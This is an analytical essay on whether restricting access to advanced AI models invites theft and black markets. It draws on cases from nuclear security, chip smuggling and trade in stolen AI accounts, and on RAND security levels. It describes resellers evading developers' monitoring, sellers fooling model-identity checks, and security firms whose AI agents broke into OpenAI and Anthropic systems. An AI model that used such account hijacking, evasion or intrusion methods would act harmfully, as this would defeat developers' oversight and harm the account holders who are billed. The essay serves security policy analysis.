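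Ukraine, another of the seven countries, is a better argument for consolidation. It sent away the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012. Some had been at a research institute in Kharkiv, which Russian forces shelled in 2022. Removing the uranium protected it from a danger that no security inspection in 2012 would have allowed for.

Having fewer holders also means depending more on each one. The number of countries holding the material stayed the same, but security got worse in the two most important ones. SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), a South Korean report on NTI's latest index, says the US score fell from 76 to 66 out of 100, the largest fall for any country since the index began. NTI mainly blamed White House orders that had weakened the independence of the American nuclear regulator. Russia's score fell by seven points to 47, and the country had made about 4,000 kilograms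 of new weapons-usable material since 2023.

### Break-ins at Pelindaba and Y-12

Intruders have broken into even the best-known stores. Pelindaba, a nuclear site near Pretoria, holds highly enriched uranium left over from South Africa's dismantled weapons programme. On the night of 7 November 2007, four armed men got through its electrified fence, switched off alarms and reached the emergency control centre, where they shot an employee, who survived. They escaped after about 45 minutes inside. A second group tried to enter from another side the same night and fled after exchanging fire with a guard. Neither group reached the uranium. Nobody has established what the men wanted, and no one has been convicted.

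In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, the main American store of highly enriched uranium. They cut through several fences and reached the outside wall of the storage building, which cost about $550 million. They painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the concrete before a guard confronted them. Some cameras had been out of order for months, and guards had grown used to false alarms. The activists chose Y-12 because of what it held, which fits the idea that keeping valuable material in one place attracts attention, although they wanted publicity rather than uranium.

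The government had spent heavily on defence at Y-12, but broken cameras and ignored alarms made the spending less effective than the contest model assumes. The same could happen at an AI company that meets every written requirement but ignores its alerts. At Y-12, though, the last barrier was the building itself, and it kept the intruders out. Two break-ins without a theft are too few to estimate how often a break-in would lead to theft, but they show that limiting the number of holders doesn't remove the need to test whether guards respond.

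### The centrifuge designs A. Q. Khan took

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got access to secret centrifuge designs through his job. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium. Urenco guarded the design of its centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the uranium needed for bombs from the more common kind. In 1974 Khan's employer gave him German documents about a new centrifuge to translate. He went back to Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

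Pakistan used this knowledge to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, which it tested in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received drawings of a warhead. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and the president pardoned him.

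Both the leak and the Mythos breach in April 2026 came through a subcontractor, and each required only a person with ordinary work access. Critics of restriction can point out that Khan had something to sell because Urenco and a few governments kept the technology to themselves. Supporters can reply that publishing the designs would have given them to every country in the 1970s, while secrecy limited them to a handful of buyers for decades. The case fits both arguments, but it also suggests that one leak can produce several new holders.

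Khan's theft is more like the theft of an AI model than a theft of uranium is, because he took information. Staff at a uranium store can weigh the stock and notice that some is missing, though this check is imperfect. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in dozens of small portions, each within the losses that the plant's accounting allowed for. But he had to take it gradually, and the plant no longer had the uranium he took. Urenco still had all of its designs after Khan left, just as a developer would still have its model's weights after someone copied them.

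Uranium can also be used up. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, and American power stations burned it as fuel. By contrast, a buyer of A. Q. Khan's designs could build as many centrifuges as it could afford, and Khan could still sell the same designs to someone else.

The designs were still harder to use than stolen weights would be. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but never produced material for a bomb, and Iran needed about two decades to enrich uranium in significant amounts. A thief with a model's weights needs powerful chips, which smugglers can supply, but doesn't need a factory for precision parts or years of practice.

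A copied design is also hard to take back. Swiss investigators found plans for a compact nuclear warhead on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered officials to destroy the files, but it could not tell whether anyone else had a copy.

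## How black markets in restricted access form

A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to governments that couldn't buy it openly. AI resellers usually sell only the use of somebody else's account. They forward customers' requests to the developer's model through stolen, shared or fraudulent accounts and pass the answers back.

This business needs customers who can't get access from the developer or don't want to pay its price. It also needs a cheap supply of accounts, because developers keep closing the ones they catch. Suppose a reseller pays *K* for an account and lets *n* customers use it for *r* dollars a day each. Suppose also that each customer adds *h* to the daily chance that the developer notices and closes the account. The account then lasts about 1/(*nh*) days, and the reseller's total revenue from it is

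*n* × *r* × 1/(*nh*) = *r*/*h*.

The number of customers cancels out, because extra customers bring in more money per day but get the account closed sooner. Resale is profitable only if *r*/*h* is greater than *K*. If each customer pays $2 a day and *h* is 1%, an account brings in about $200, so the reseller must get it for less. If an account with access to Mythos costs $20,000 to obtain, and the developer watches it closely enough to make *h* 10%, each customer would have to pay more than $2,000 a day.

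These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores running costs and the risk of prison. But it suggests that close monitoring wouldn't necessarily end resale. It would price out ordinary customers and leave buyers who value the capability highly.

### Why people buy from resellers

Some black-market customers could buy from the developer but want to pay less. Others live in a country that the developer doesn't serve. A few may want a capability that the developer would withhold from them regardless of where they live or how much they offer to pay. Only demand from this last group supports the claim that tiered access creates a black market. If Anthropic released Mythos to everyone in its supported countries tomorrow, a student in Ohio would still want cheaper Claude, and a programmer in Beijing would still need a way around the regional block.

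Prices can help to tell these motives apart. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for the public Fable 5.2, so if a reseller could charge more for Mythos, the difference would show roughly what the restriction is worth to buyers. A price above the official one is good evidence that people are paying for something they can't otherwise get. A discount is harder to interpret, because it shows that the reseller's supply is cheap but not whether customers had another way to get the model.

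### The market in 2026

Almost everything researchers have found on sale is discounted access to models the public can already buy. In August, researchers at Okta, a company that sells login security, described a service called Poison Claude, which charged 5–15% of the official price for Anthropic's models. According to The Hacker News, a configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them listed as active. Since that is nearly all of them, "active" may only mean that an account was open. A similar service, Ecomagent, had almost 970 users by one estimate. The models on offer were Claude Opus 4.8, some older Claude models and an OpenAI coding model, all generally available.

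Poison Claude told customers it relied on free credits that cloud companies give to new accounts. Other resellers use stolen accounts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes findings that Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response company, published in November. One service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100–250. Google inferred from this gap that Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys.

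The victims of these thefts can lose far more than the resellers earn. Someone supplying Jet Night made over 500,000 calls to AI models from one company's account in under eight hours, leaving the company with nearly $1 million in charges. Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to bring in that much. The service also announced several outages, which probably happened because victims had noticed the thefts and revoked their keys, so its customers got a less reliable product than they could have bought officially.

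Demand seems strong enough to use up a stolen account very quickly. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that in May the security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests go through a hijacked account in two minutes, many apparently from a reseller's customers. SecurityBrief reports that Google found average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled during the year. The average may have risen because more people want stolen access, because the models have improved, or because sellers started offering more expensive accounts.

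Google's researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer closes the account. The 97% figure is the largest advertised discount, so it doesn't show what people usually pay or whether the accounts worked.

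An earlier operation offered smaller discounts on a wider range of models. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes silver.inc, a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers during the winter of 2025–26.

| Seller | What it offered | Price compared with the official one | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| silver.inc (Techzine) | Models from over 30 providers | 40–60% lower | Not given |
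| Poison Claude (The Hacker News) | Claude models | 85–95% lower | 881 |
| Ecomagent (The Hacker News) | Claude and an OpenAI coding model | Lower, amount not given | Nearly 970 |
| Jet Night (Help Net Security) | Supposedly the most advanced models | 40–76% lower | Not given |
| Various underground sellers (LB.ua) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Up to 97% lower | Not given |

Nobody has published a good estimate of the whole market's size. The two services with known user numbers had fewer than 2,000 users between them, but they became known partly through mistakes and may not be typical. Mandiant sees only the companies that ask it for help, and those companies probably had larger losses than average. Okta, CrowdStrike and Google also sell security products, which could bias their reports, but the individual bills and user counts are specific enough to be useful.

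The way thieves obtain ordinary accounts is weak evidence that they pursue concentrated value. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) analysed stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of valid logins for AI and other technology companies, along with dozens of API keys. Malware this widespread collects whatever it finds. Some of Mandiant's clients hadn't been using the AI services that the thieves ran up bills on. A stolen account wouldn't normally give access to Mythos, because the developer has to approve each user first. But the same malware might infect an approved user's computer by chance, and the thief could then discover that the login was worth more than the others.

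### China's transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in mainland China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. Chinese developers get around this by paying "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward their requests. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found that access usually cost 70–90% less than Anthropic charges.

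The underground market for Claude in China is partly a result of the ban. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article, reports that people in China can generally set up and keep their own ChatGPT accounts, whereas Anthropic more aggressively closes accounts it suspects are Chinese. The article links the underground market to this contest between Anthropic and its users in China. That suggests stricter enforcement creates more business for resellers, though Claude's particular popularity with Chinese programmers may also explain some of the demand. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, someone who works in an ordinary Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and similar services.

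Transfer stations charge low prices, although the ban alone should push prices above the official price. Qian describes three ways a station can still make money. It can obtain access cheaply and charge a margin, secretly give customers a cheaper model, and sell records of their requests and the model's answers, which other developers could use as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that these records are the main source of profit, but nobody has verified how often resellers sell them or who buys them.

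Qian also found that few sellers run the whole business. Account merchants supply the transfer stations, which serve individual developers, companies and smaller resellers. When Anthropic closes a station's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours. Banning one reseller therefore removes little supply as long as accounts are plentiful.

Reselling access this way would be harder at the highest levels of restricted access. An organisation with Specialized Access can have at most 25 users, and a reseller who loses an account can't buy another from a merchant with thousands in stock. Hundreds of strangers using one such account would also be conspicuous, though a reseller with two or three clients might not be.

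Resale weakens the developer's monitoring at every level of access. Anthropic sees requests from the reseller's account and can't easily tell which came from the same person, so a misuser who splits an attack across several accounts is harder to catch. But the reseller can read every request, so a criminal who hides from Anthropic this way reveals his plans to another criminal, who might sell them or use them for blackmail.

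### Whether anyone has resold Mythos

A claim that Chinese resellers were offering Mythos circulated in June 2026 and remains unconfirmed. The closest support comes from TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026), which relays a Semafor report on the reasons for the American export controls on Mythos, along with a claim that an organisation linked to China had accessed Anthropic's models. Even if that claim is true, the organisation could have gained access without a reseller.

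The claim may have started with people confusing two models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public early that month, and many people who tried it soon posted about it on Chinese social media. Fable is Mythos with safeguards, so a reseller could have advertised it under the more impressive name. The only unauthorised users Anthropic has confirmed are the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April, and there are no reports that they sold access.

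An advertisement for access to Mythos wouldn't prove much, since anyone can write one. Better evidence would be a test purchase in which the model did something that public models couldn't, or an announcement by Anthropic that it had traced a reseller to an approved organisation.

The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring. If access to Mythos is expensive to obtain and closely watched, a rational reseller would offer it privately to a few rich buyers, much as exploit brokers do, rather than announce it on Telegram. Trenchant's exploits were on sale for about two and a half years before the company noticed. But a reseller would now have to compete with open-weight models that come close to Mythos Preview, so buyers would probably pay less for that version than before.

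The level of access also affects what a buyer would get. Defense Access accounts are the easiest to obtain, so they are probably the most likely to end up for sale. But the filters at that level still stop most multi-stage attacks, so a resold Red Team account would be far more dangerous, though fewer exist.

### Buyers who can't check the goods

A reseller's customer can judge what they bought only by the model's answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular services, asking each for eight models.

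Researchers identified the models by asking each service a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model (46%), the service appeared to supply a different model from the one it was selling. One service charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

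The 46% probably overstates how often the services cheated. In four of the 11 mismatches, the test identified a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, which would be an odd choice for a service trying to cut costs. Some of the identifications may also be wrong. The model identified as GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, while a small open model that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves scored 3% on the same problems. Their method was right 96% of the time in a trial where they knew the answers, but that trial covered only a few substitutions.

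Customers can also get poor answers from the right model. All three services seemed to provide the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They found no relationship between a service's price and the quality of its answers, though 24 data points from three sellers could easily be too few to detect a modest one.

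Better tests may not solve the problem, because sellers can adapt to them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest seller can try to recognise test questions and use the genuine model only for those, or switch at random between the genuine model and a substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one well enough to fool an identity check.

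Zhang and colleagues compare this trade to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons". Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Suppose a month of genuine Mythos access is worth $1,000 to a buyer and a cheap substitute is worth $50. If half the sellers are honest, the buyer should pay no more than $525. An honest seller who needs $600 to cover the cost and risk of a stolen account will leave, and only fraudulent sellers will remain. In this example, honest sellers stay only if they make up at least 58% of all sellers.

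Fraud therefore limits a black market in restricted models, but serious buyers can partly overcome it. They can refuse to pay until the model has written an exploit that a weaker one couldn't, or pay in instalments, as Operation Zero did. The buyers who most need an exceptional capability are also the most likely to notice if it is missing, because a substitute can fall further short on harder tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one substitute came within 2 percentage points of the advertised model on a set of science questions but fell 11 points short on harder mathematics.

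### Fake hacking models

Beginners are easier to cheat. Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that a "hacker AI" called WormGPT was an ordinary Mistral model. It was advertised as able to scan networks and create viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection. According to Kommersant, both features were fake, and services of this kind cost $60–700.

The Russian newspaper Vedomosti gives other estimates of the trade. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE estimated that standard subscriptions cost $20–50 a month, premium ones $200–350, and a few as much as $1,000. The security company Group-IB reported in January that at least three sellers of criminal AI models had over 1,000 customers between them. A malware analyst quoted by the newspaper said that people who buy tools for cyberattacks are unlikely to go to the police to get their money back.

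These prices are better evidence than any discount on Claude for the third motive, the wish for a withheld capability. WormGPT's customers paid for a model they could have downloaded for free, because they thought it would help with things that ordinary models refuse. But only a small minority of its registered users paid, and some of the others may have tried it and found it useless. The demand also comes from refusals in general, and would exist even if developers offered no restricted level to anyone.

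So far, sellers in the AI market have offered plenty of genuine access at a discount and some fake access at a premium. Critics of tiered access predict that genuine restricted access will sell at a premium, but no public examples have appeared yet.

### Three older markets

Researchers have had longer to study black markets in other restricted goods. Code-signing certificates resemble tiered access, because companies issue them only to software publishers whose identity they have checked. The ingredients of methamphetamine have legitimate uses, and the US government has repeatedly tightened its controls on them. It also restricts exports of AI chips.

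The table's entries on certificates draw on Kozák and colleagues' *Issued for Abuse* (2018) and prices reported by the security company Recorded Future. The entries on methamphetamine draw on Dobkin and Nicosia's *The War on Drugs* (2009). The estimate of smuggled chips comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the chip prices come from Reuters and the Financial Times.

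| Good | How much supply the market provided | How quickly | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-signing certificates | Enough to become malware authors' main source by 2017 | Not measured | $299 for an ordinary certificate, $1,599 for the highest grade |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Nearly all of what the government had cut off | Drug prices recovered in 4 months, purity and harm in about 18 | The drug's price tripled, then returned to its old level |
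| AI chips | Between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 | On sale within 8 months of the first controls | About double in 2023, about 50% extra in 2025 |

### Certificates for malware

A code-signing certificate lets a publisher attach a digital signature to a program, so that Windows can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it. Windows is more likely to flag unsigned programs, so malware authors want certificates too. Security researchers used to think malware authors mostly stole certificates from honest companies or applied for them under false names.

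Kozák and colleagues studied four leading underground sellers and a collection of recently signed malware, and found that by 2017 buying a certificate from such a seller had overtaken both older methods. The sellers mainly offered new certificates issued by a legitimate authority, so the vetting had failed without anyone breaking into a holder's systems. Demand grew partly because Microsoft made certificates more useful for getting past SmartScreen, a Windows feature that warns users about unfamiliar programs.

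The black market in code-signing certificates is probably the best precedent for people who pass AI vetting dishonestly and resell their access. A specialist can learn to satisfy the reviewers and then sell the result to many people who couldn't. The highest-grade certificates involved stricter checks and cost over five times as much as ordinary ones, so the checks seem to have made supply scarcer without ending it. But part of the price difference reflects how much better the expensive certificates worked, and we can't tell from the study how many malware authors gave up because they couldn't afford one.

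Certificates are also easier to resell than hosted access in one respect, because the authority that issues a certificate doesn't see each program the owner signs. It may learn of the abuse only when somebody finds signed malware. With hosted access, Anthropic can examine requests as they arrive.

### The shortage of methamphetamine in 1995

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that may have supplied over half the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationally. Dobkin and Nicosia found from Californian records that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from about 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use of the drug among people under arrest by 55%. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially.

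The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. Producers had evidently found other suppliers.

Either side of the AI dispute could cite this episode. The black market replaced almost everything the government had removed, which suggests that restriction fails in the long run, but there was much less harm in the meantime. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the intervention prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Such a pause gives drug users no lasting benefit unless they quit, but software companies can use it to fix flaws permanently, and Anthropic expected other developers to catch up within a year anyway. A restriction that resellers take 18 months to defeat might therefore last long enough.

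The AI black market will probably recover faster than the methamphetamine market did, because a drug producer needs chemicals for every batch, while a transfer station needs only another account. Restricted accounts are scarcer than ordinary ones, though.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) later studied state laws that limited sales of cold medicines containing a key ingredient of methamphetamine. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about a third, but the laboratories that closed were small, and they found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Large producers had other sources of the ingredient. If people who misuse AI behave similarly, restricting access will mostly stop amateurs.

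### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. By June 2023, Reuters reporters found sellers in Shenzhen offering Nvidia's A100 for about $20,000, twice its usual price. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

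That range is so wide that 140,000 is only a rough estimate. For comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20 chips in China in 2024. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. If both figures are roughly right, smugglers supplied about one advanced chip for every seven that Chinese customers bought legally, and most of the smuggled chips were more powerful.

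In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened the rules again. A rack with eight of the newest chips cost about $490,000, roughly 50% more than in the US. Smugglers buy the chips at close to full price, so the premium covers their costs and risk as well as their profit. Resellers of stolen AI accounts pay far less for their stock, which is why Chinese customers can get Claude at a discount while paying extra for the chips, though both are banned.

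Prosecutors have caught some large operations. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about eight months, and the authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. But the chips in this case were worth less than a sixth of what the Financial Times thought had reached China in three months.

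## AI developers as targets

Smugglers can supply the chips to run an advanced model, but the model has to come from whoever trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI hold every model they restrict, along with the code and the plans for the next model, and they employ the people who know how to build it. If concentrated capability attracts attackers, these two companies should attract more of them than any customer does. Both have many attackers, but it is harder to tell whether restricted access is the reason.

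### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) matches five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to five classes of attack. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by a leading spy service. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions, which the table summarises.

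| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
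| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders have much smaller budgets than criminal syndicates, but RAND puts the two in the same class because it thinks defending against either takes a similar investment.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 matters most for the concentration claim. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run standard operations more than 100 times a year, but top-priority ones only a handful of times. If restricting a model persuades a government to make the model's developer a top priority, the attacker's budget can grow 100-fold, and SL4 security is no longer enough. If the developer was already a top priority, restriction may change very little.

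It is hard to say which level the developers have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already have the basic measures in SL1 and SL2 and could start on SL3 now. They expect some SL4 and SL5 measures to require government help. These judgments do not come from an inspection. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, its standard for protecting weights did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that target the company specifically. A company that meets only that standard would fall short of SL3 against some insiders, and well short of SL5.

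### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few servers and closely control which people and programs can read them. SL2 already rules out storing them on laptops. The know-how for building the model is much more scattered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its most valuable parts algorithmic insights, which include new model designs, ways to clean training data and cheaper ways to run a finished model. The same insight may exist in code, a presentation, a chat channel and several researchers' heads.

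Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important insights in AI, such as the attention mechanism that modern language models use, are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

RAND consulted 20 experts in 2025 and listed 44 ways to steal insights. Six were additions to the 2024 framework, including surveillance inside the office, looking over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees. The experts thought even an amateur could use some of the methods, such as finding exposed passwords or badly configured systems. They were most concerned about human intelligence, which covers bribery, planted job candidates and employees who say too much at a conference. The judgements of 20 experts are a reasonable guide to what a company should check, but not to how often each kind of theft happens.

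Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided they have enough chips, data and engineers. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A stolen technique that halves it again therefore equals about eight months of average progress.

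The defence RAND emphasises most is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the know-how their work requires. At the equivalent of SL2 for insights, this is an informal habit. At the equivalent of SL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company can reach only one. At the equivalent of SL5, researchers can't work on the most sensitive insights from home and may have to live on site. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict separation would slow them down. The experts largely agreed that high security is expensive but disagreed about when it is worth it.

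Limiting the number of customers does not protect engineers' knowledge of how to build a model like Mythos. If Anthropic cut the holders of Mythos to ten organisations, a spy could still try to recruit the same engineers.

### Two engineers

Insiders were taking AI secrets before any developer introduced tiered access. In March 2024, US authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The Department of Justice accused him of stealing more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two companies based in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

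The second case has not reached trial. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives met each other and government officials. OpenAI's security staff found the recorder wrapped in toilet paper two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The authorities arrested the engineer on 9 October. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations.

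Prosecutors have since alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging the engineer to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he was due to fly to Riyadh three days after his arrest, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. On 23 November, prosecutors told the court that his computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of which might involve trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and that his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

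The Tom's Hardware article *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out that the 27 October indictment does not charge the engineer with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage. In November, the judge said he was concerned about keeping the engineer in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

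Even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence that restricting a capability to a few holders makes them better targets. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Recordings of executives could reveal the company's partnerships and technical progress, but they wouldn't let anyone use GPT-6 Cyber. A country that wants its own AI industry would value such information even if OpenAI sold every model to everyone.

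### Break-ins through ordinary software

Some OpenAI employees were worried about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 an outsider broke into the company's Slack, its internal messaging program, and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company. Those channels may still have held sensitive research, since the five people said that much of the research documentation used to be on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code.

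OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls, and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One source told Reuters that an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. Several of the complaints concern past practices, so both the employees' complaints and OpenAI's account of its current security may be accurate.

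Competition may explain why developers did not do this work sooner. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In the contest model, a holder spends too little on defence when outsiders bear most of the harm from a theft. A developer in a race has another reason to underspend, because engineers assigned to security can't work on the next model.

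Two friendly break-ins in 2026 tested these defences. In July, three researchers from Hacktron, a security startup, started with a bug in OpenAI's community forum and took over employees' ChatGPT accounts. They used one of those accounts to reach OpenAI's main code repository. This took less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). The researchers proposed one harmless code change and stopped without reading the repository's code.

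The attackers spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). RAND's SL2 should usually stop an attack of about this size, with three people working for three days on that budget. Because SL2 isn't expected to stop every such attack, one success doesn't prove that OpenAI's systems fall below it. But RAND set its budgets in 2024, and AI agents now let an attacker do more with the same money, so a company that could stop a $10,000 attack then may not be able to stop one now.

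In October, Cathedral, another security startup, got into Anthropic's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days without success before its AI agents got in through flaws in business software from other suppliers. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. According to Reuters, Cathedral said the messages included some from channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models.

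Press accounts of the attack rely on Cathedral's report, which the Washington Post obtained, and on Anthropic's response. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral sells AI security services and has an interest in making the attack look serious, while Anthropic has an interest in playing it down. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings for the Post, considered them significant and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

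Infobae argues that each AI developer is in effect two companies, one that guards its models closely and one that pays salaries and sells licences using ordinary business software. The distinction is useful, but the article goes too far when it says that the protections around the models repelled the attacks. Hacktron stopped at the code repository, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so neither break-in shows whether the attackers could have reached the weights.

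In October, criminals twice breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known criminal group stole billing information and credentials in the first attack. In the second, intruders got in through a cloud provider, took datasets and other AI-related data, and ran an unauthorised program on Fireworks' development machines.

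The Fireworks case provides a rough comparison with the developers of restricted models. Notion, a software company affected by the attacks, used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hackers still targeted Fireworks because it had credentials, computing power and customers' data. Fireworks linked the attacks to the wider theft and resale of AI accounts, a trade that doesn't depend on restricted capabilities.

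### Leaks of model weights

None of these accounts describes the theft of a leading model's weights, nor was such a theft reported in the April incident, in which outsiders used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. This is only modestly reassuring, since a spy service would have no reason to announce such a theft.

Model weights have leaked from people who received copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on 4chan. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's older models. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Both are good evidence for keeping weights on the developer's servers and giving users hosted access, but little evidence of how attractive Anthropic or OpenAI is to a thief.

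### Copying a model by using it

A competitor can also obtain some of a model's capability through distillation, without stealing anything from the developer's servers. It sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy is imperfect because the competitor's model learns only from the answers it sees. The competitor also needs a reasonably good model to start with and enough chips to train it. But each request can look like ordinary use, so the developer may not notice the distillation until it compares activity across many accounts.

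In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and wants the government to limit their access to chips. They don't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result. But if the figures are roughly right, rival developers obtained a great deal of Claude's output without obtaining its weights.

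Restricting access probably makes distillation harder. About 200 organisations had Mythos in June. If 16 million exchanges were divided equally among them, each organisation would account for 80,000 and would have good reason to ask who was sending them. But a hijacked account could supply many answers quickly. The stolen account that CrowdStrike watched in May handled nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that rate, 16 million would take less than three hours, though a developer that monitors its restricted accounts should notice such a burst.

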